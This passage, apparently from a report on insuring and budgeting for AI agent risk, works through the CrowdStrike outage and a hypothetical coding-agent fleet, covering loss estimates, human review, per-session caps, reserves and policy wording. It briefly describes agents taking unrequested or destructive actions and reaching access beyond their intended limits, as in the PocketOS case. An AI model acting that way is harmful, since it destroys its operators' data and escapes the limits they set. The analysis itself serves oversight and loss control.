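If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to 1 per cent of the affected devices and stopped when they crashed, about 80,000 devices would have failed instead of eight million. Staging an update works this well only if the fault appears during the trial. A fault triggered by a certain date, or by a particular message from an attacker, could pass the trial and later affect every device.

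A deployer should stage changes to its agents' instructions, tools and permissions as well as new models, because any of these changes could trigger a fault that earlier tests missed. CrowdStrike had relied on tests from March, and the fault had no effect until the July update supplied data that triggered it. A deployer may have no control over changes its model provider makes, unless the provider lets it stay on a fixed version.

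An insurer can pass part of a shared loss to a reinsurer, which may also cover unrelated risks such as storms. This makes the insurer more likely to pay claims but, like insurance itself, does not reduce the damage.

Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10 to 20 per cent of companies' losses from the CrowdStrike outage, because many companies had agreed to bear large losses themselves and had low policy limits. Even so, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the risk analysts CyberCube thought the outage might be the worst single loss for cyber insurers in 20 years.

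For much larger catastrophes, Trout and colleagues suggest a public backstop like the one for American nuclear power. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident, the industry jointly covers about the next $13 billion, and the government takes responsibility beyond that. A backstop for AI would move the largest losses to taxpayers. It could also reduce those losses if the government required better safeguards in return, but an unconditional guarantee might make companies less careful.

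An ordinary deployer is more likely to have trouble with the wording of its own insurance policy. Trout and colleagues advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by a failure at the model provider. A policy with this exclusion would cover isolated mistakes by the deployer's agents, which the deployer might have been able to pay for itself, but not a faulty model update that affected its whole fleet.

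## A worked budget for a fleet of coding agents

A hypothetical software firm plans to run 200,000 coding-agent sessions a year. It has finished a pilot of 10,000 sessions, one of which caused a loss. The firm must decide how much money to set aside, how much review to pay for and what its agents may access. Every input in the table is an assumption, and another firm would substitute its own.

| Assumed input | Value |
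|---|---|
| Sessions planned | 200,000 a year |
| Pilot result | One loss event in 10,000 sessions |
| Median loss | $2,000 |
| Spread of losses (sigma) | 2, with 2.5 as an alternative |
| Cost of a review | $5 a session |
| Share of expected loss in the riskiest 20% of sessions | 75% |
| Share of harm that reviewers catch | 80% |
| Most that one session can destroy, if capped | $250,000 |

### Frequency, severity and the bad year

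The pilot's raw rate would mean 20 loss events a year at full scale. One event is thin evidence, so the firm uses a Jeffreys prior, a standard starting point for someone with no earlier information. For a count of rare events, it amounts to adding half an event:

mean rate = (1 + ½) ÷ 10,000 = 1.5 per 10,000 sessions

The mean estimate is 30 events a year. The 95 per cent upper limit is 3.9 per 10,000 sessions, or about 78 events a year. The mean would have been 10 events a year if the pilot had had no losses, and 50 if it had had two. The estimate also assumes that later sessions will resemble the pilot's. If staff gave the agents their easiest work first, the true rate will be higher.

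For severity, the firm assumes a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Half of all losses are below $2,000, but with a sigma of 2 about one in 40 exceeds $100,000. These large losses pull up the mean:

mean loss = $2,000 × e^(σ²/2) = $2,000 × e² ≈ $14,800

Thirty such events give an expected loss of about $443,000 a year. At the upper limit for frequency, it is $1.15 million.

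The single-loss approximation gives the tail. A thousand years would contain 30,000 loss events, so the firm needs the loss that only one event in 30,000 exceeds. That loss lies 3.99 standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve:

one-in-1,000 year ≈ $2,000 × e^(2 × 3.99) ≈ $5.8 million

This is slightly too low because it leaves out the year's other losses. *Fast, Accurate, Straightforward Extreme Quantiles of Compound Loss Distributions* (Opdyke, 2016) uses a version of the formula that adds the expected loss, which would give $6.3 million. For losses of this shape, the plain formula is 4.5 per cent below the exact values in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) at 10 events a year and 13.5 per cent below them at 100. Adding the expected loss reduces both errors to less than 1 per cent.

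Misestimating sigma causes a much larger error. If sigma is 2.5 instead of 2, the median loss is still $2,000, but the mean loss rises to about $45,500.

| Loss events a year | Sigma | Expected loss | One-in-1,000 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | $443,000 | $5.8 million |
| 78 | 2 | $1.15 million | $9.1 million |
| 30 | 2.5 | $1.37 million | $42.7 million |
| 78 | 2.5 | $3.6 million | $74 million |

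Multiplying the frequency by 2.6 raises the tail by just over half. Raising sigma by a quarter multiplies the tail by seven.

### Why the pilot cannot settle the tail

The pilot produced one loss, which is almost no evidence about how widely losses vary. A $2,000 loss would be only 1.25 times as likely with a sigma of 2 as with 2.5, and a $20,000 loss would be almost equally likely with either.

The firm would need about 110 losses to tell them apart with a 5 per cent risk of error either way. At 30 losses a year, that would take nearly four years, and the agents and their work would have to stay the same throughout. The calculation also assumes that losses are lognormal. Opdyke warns that statistical tests often select the wrong severity distribution because loss records are scarce and mix different kinds of event. Even an analyst who knew the right distribution would need far more data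 than any firm has. In one example Opdyke cites, which uses a fairly light-tailed lognormal, estimating the extreme loss to within 10 per cent takes 50,000 to 100,000 years of records.

Borrowing figures from Xu and colleagues would not help much, because theirs are also assumptions. For coding agents, they assume a mean loss of $24,300 per event and a sigma of 1. With 30 events a year, those values would raise the firm's expected annual loss to $730,000 but reduce the loss in a one-in-1,000 year to roughly $1.7 million.

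The firm should therefore look for a plan it could afford whether the figure is $5.8 million or $42.7 million, rather than try to choose between the two.

### How much review to buy

The firm can have someone check a session's proposed changes before they take effect. Reviewing the riskiest 20 per cent of sessions avoids 60 per cent of the expected loss, because those sessions account for 75 per cent of it and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the harm in them.

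| Sessions reviewed | Cost | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 40,000 | $200,000 | $266,000 |
| Other 160,000 | $800,000 | $89,000 |

By the stopping rule set out earlier, the firm should review the first group and leave the second alone. The conclusion about the second group is more certain, because even with 78 events a year and a sigma of 2.5, reviewing those sessions would avoid about $710,000 in losses, which is less than the review would cost.

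The case for reviewing the riskiest group is weaker than it appears from the table. Review costs $200,000 and those sessions carry about $332,000 of expected loss, so reviewers must catch 60 per cent of the harm to cover their cost. Yan's participants, who approved a simulated agent's actions one by one, stopped 60 per cent of the unrequested ones. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, and reviewers like them would avoid $45,000 of losses. An automated approver that matched the 89 per cent catch rate in Anthropic's test would avoid $296,000. The firm should plant some harmful changes and measure how many its own reviewers catch before committing the money.

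It also has to identify the riskiest sessions. In Xu and colleagues' simulated data, a score based only on an action's reversibility and the extent of its effects ranked risk almost as well as their full score (a rank correlation of 0.92 against 0.95). Real sessions are harder to rank, and on those the full score separated good runs from bad ones only modestly. If the 20 per cent of sessions chosen for review accounted for less than 56 per cent of the expected loss, reviewing them would cost more than it saved.

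At $60 an hour, the $5 price pays for five minutes of an engineer's time. Xu and colleagues assume an engineer's review costs $80, which would be justified only for sessions with an expected loss above $100. The expected loss in the riskiest group averages $8.31, so a careful review would make sense for something like a live database migration, with automated checks for the rest.

Review reduces extreme annual losses by a smaller proportion than the average. If it cuts events of all sizes by the same proportion, from 30 a year in total to 12, the average annual loss falls by 60 per cent, but the loss in a one-in-1,000 year falls by only 36 per cent, from $5.8 million to about $3.7 million. That loss would fall further if reviewers were especially good at spotting the most destructive changes, but the firm has no evidence that its reviewers are.

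### Capping what one session can destroy

A cap directly limits the large losses that the firm cannot estimate. The firm could give each session access to only one project, keep backups where no agent can reach them, and test that it can restore from them. Suppose these measures cap the worst loss from one session at $250,000, including repair costs.

The single-loss approximation does not work with a cap, so the capped rows below use another method from *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*. It fits a shifted gamma curve with the same mean, variance and skewness as the year's total loss. The results are rough, but good enough to compare plans.

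| Plan | Expected loss, sigma 2 | Expected loss, sigma 2.5 | One-in-1,000 year, sigma 2 | One-in-1,000 year, sigma 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review or cap | $443,000 | $1.37 million | $5.8 million | $42.7 million |
| Review only | $177,000 | $546,000 | $3.7 million | $24.5 million |
| Cap only | $352,000 | $589,000 | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Review and cap | $141,000 | $236,000 | $0.8 million | $1.1 million |

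Without a cap, the tail varies sevenfold depending on sigma, which the firm doesn't know. With both controls, it varies by about 40 per cent, which a firm can cover by holding a slightly larger reserve.

The cap also makes review less valuable because it leaves smaller losses to prevent. Reviewing the riskiest sessions would now prevent $211,000 in losses if sigma is 2, barely more than the review costs, and $354,000 if sigma is 2.5. The firm keeps the review because it saves more than it costs in both cases, but it should build the cap first. The cap has drawbacks too, such as extra backup storage and slower work on tasks that span several projects.

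All of this depends on the cap actually holding. To avoid a surprise like the one at PocketOS, the firm has to search for stray credentials and attempt the forbidden actions itself.

A cap on each session does not prevent the common causes discussed earlier from producing many losses at once. The firm runs about 550 sessions a day. If a bad model update made 2 per cent of one day's sessions destructive, the 11 resulting losses could total $2.75 million. So the firm also stops every agent after two losses on the same day. With 12 independent losses a year, two would fall on the same day by chance only about once in five years. The stop helps only if the firm discovers losses within hours.

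### The budget in four parts

The firm can now divide its budget into an allowance, a reserve, a cap and a list of exclusions.

| Part | Decision |
|---|---|
| Operating allowance | $180,000 a year for losses, plus $200,000 for review |
| Reserve or insurance limit | $1 million |
| Cap | $250,000 a session, and a halt for all agents after two loss events in a day |
| Exclusions | Leaks of customers' personal data, actions on other organisations' systems, and deletion of data without a tested backup |

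The allowance lies between the two expected losses with both controls, $141,000 and $236,000. The allowance and reserve total $1.18 million, slightly more than the losses in a one-in-1,000 year in the worse case. But if the frequency is also at its upper limit, review would leave 31 loss events a year, and a one-in-1,000 year would cost about $1.8 million. The allowance and reserve would then cover the losses in roughly 95 years out of 100.

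A firm that cannot spare $1 million could insure part of the risk. Suppose a policy pays the part of each loss above $50,000, up to $200,000 a claim. With 12 events a year, the insurer would pay an average of $47,000 a year if sigma is 2 and $115,000 if it is 2.5. The premium would be higher because it would also include charges for tail risk and expenses, as in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of how firms adopt AI.

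The policy's wording could matter more than its price. If a bad update causes 11 losses of $100,000 each, this policy pays $550,000 when they count as 11 claims but only $200,000 when they count as one. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers specify what makes several losses a single claim. The firm also needs cover for damage to its own systems, which is separate from cover for claims by customers.

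The fleet's operator should find out from its insurer whether agent errors are covered before it reduces its reserve. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients of insurance brokers have not checked their cover. Cyber policies may not fill the gap. Reuters reports that insurers are still working out whether an autonomous agent fits their definition of an attacker and who is liable for what it does.

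The exclusions have no loss allowance, and the firm enforces them by withholding access. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, which describes Google's approach to reliability, calls 100 per cent the wrong target for "basically everything" but makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. The firm's exclusions are similar exceptions. Some useful work needs the forbidden access, so staff must do it instead. If they do 4,000 tasks a year that an agent could have done for $20 less each, the exclusions cost $80,000 a year. The budget should include that figure so that managers can see what the protection costs. It should also have a separate line for responding to a failed exclusion, for example by notifying customers.

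### When to revise the plan

The number of loss events is a better signal that something has changed than the amount spent. Even if every assumption is right and sigma is 2, a few large losses would take the firm over its $180,000 allowance in roughly three years out of ten.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Seven loss events in a quarter | Remove write access from the riskiest kinds of session until the firm finds the cause |
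| One loss above $36,000 | Write a review and make at least one urgent repair |
| A new model, or wider permissions | Estimate the frequency again and repeat the search for what agents can reach |
| A loss above the cap, or any excluded harm | Stop the agents concerned, because a safeguard has failed |

The firm expects three loss events a quarter after review. At that frequency, it would see seven or more in about 3 per cent of quarters. If the true frequency is at the upper limit, the firm has a 66 per cent chance of seeing seven or more in the first quarter.

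The $36,000 threshold is a fifth of the annual loss allowance and adapts a rule in Thurgood's error budget policy. A loss that large should happen about once a year if sigma is 2. The policy also covers repeated small failures. If one class of outage uses more than a fifth of a quarter's budget, the team must give the problem top priority in the next quarter's plan. Disputes about the numbers go to the chief technology officer. The firm needs a similar arrangement for disputes, because a team that wants its agents back will have reasons to classify a loss as something else.

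Xu and colleagues recommend that the insurer reassess the risk or change the premium after a major model upgrade. They would also let the insurer reduce or void the cover if the firm moved a coding agent into financial or medical decisions without the insurer's agreement.

A year of operation would make the frequency estimate more precise. If the firm records 12 loss events in 200,000 sessions, the same Jeffreys method gives a mean of 12.5 events a year and an upper limit of about 19. The upper limit is then 1.5 times the mean, compared with 2.6 times after the pilot.

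The estimate of severity would improve much more slowly. At 12 losses a year, the firm would take about nine years to collect the 110 needed to distinguish a sigma of 2 from 2.5, and the cap would hide the size of the largest ones. Review has left fewer losses to learn from. The firm can partly make up for this by estimating what each intercepted error would have cost. Those estimates are guesses, but there would be about 18 a year, and some would be for the kind of large loss the firm has never had.

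### How each view would change the plan

On the banking view, the reserve and the loss records matter most. The firm would drop the one-in-1,000 figures, which mostly reflect its choice of sigma, and size the reserve from scenarios instead. The $1 million would pay for four sessions that each reached the cap. If the firm thought a bad update could do more damage than that before the halt took effect, it would hold more. It would also record the cause of every loss, so that 11 losses from one update appeared as a single event.

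Supporters of pricing each task would object that the teams using the agents pay nothing for the risk. Without review or a cap, a flat charge would be $2.22 a session, while a risk-based charge would be $8.31 for the riskiest group and 69 cents for the others. A team with 1,000 sessions in the riskiest group would owe $8,310, and could save more than $7,600 if it could do the same work with safer permissions. The firm would pass those charges on to an insurer instead of holding the full reserve, if it found a policy that covered its agents' mistakes.

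A firm that preferred to set a failure allowance and revise it would spend little time on severity. It would start with fewer sessions and narrower permissions, then expand while the count of loss events stayed low. But a cautious start produces little evidence. With 25,000 sessions in the first quarter instead of 50,000, the firm would expect only one or two loss events after review, so it would have to rely on near misses to decide whether to expand.

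Under the fourth view, the firm would exclude more harms and review more sessions. Reviewing the other 160,000 sessions costs nine times the loss it avoids, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. But British safety regulators have suggested that, for high risks, a precaution should be required unless it costs more than about ten times the loss it avoids. By that standard, the firm would have to review every session. With the cap in place and a sigma of 2, the ratio rises to 11, and the firm could stop after the riskiest group. Supporters of this view would not apply the ratio to the excluded harms. If a coding task required live customer records and the firm could not prevent the agent from sending them elsewhere, a member of staff would do the task.
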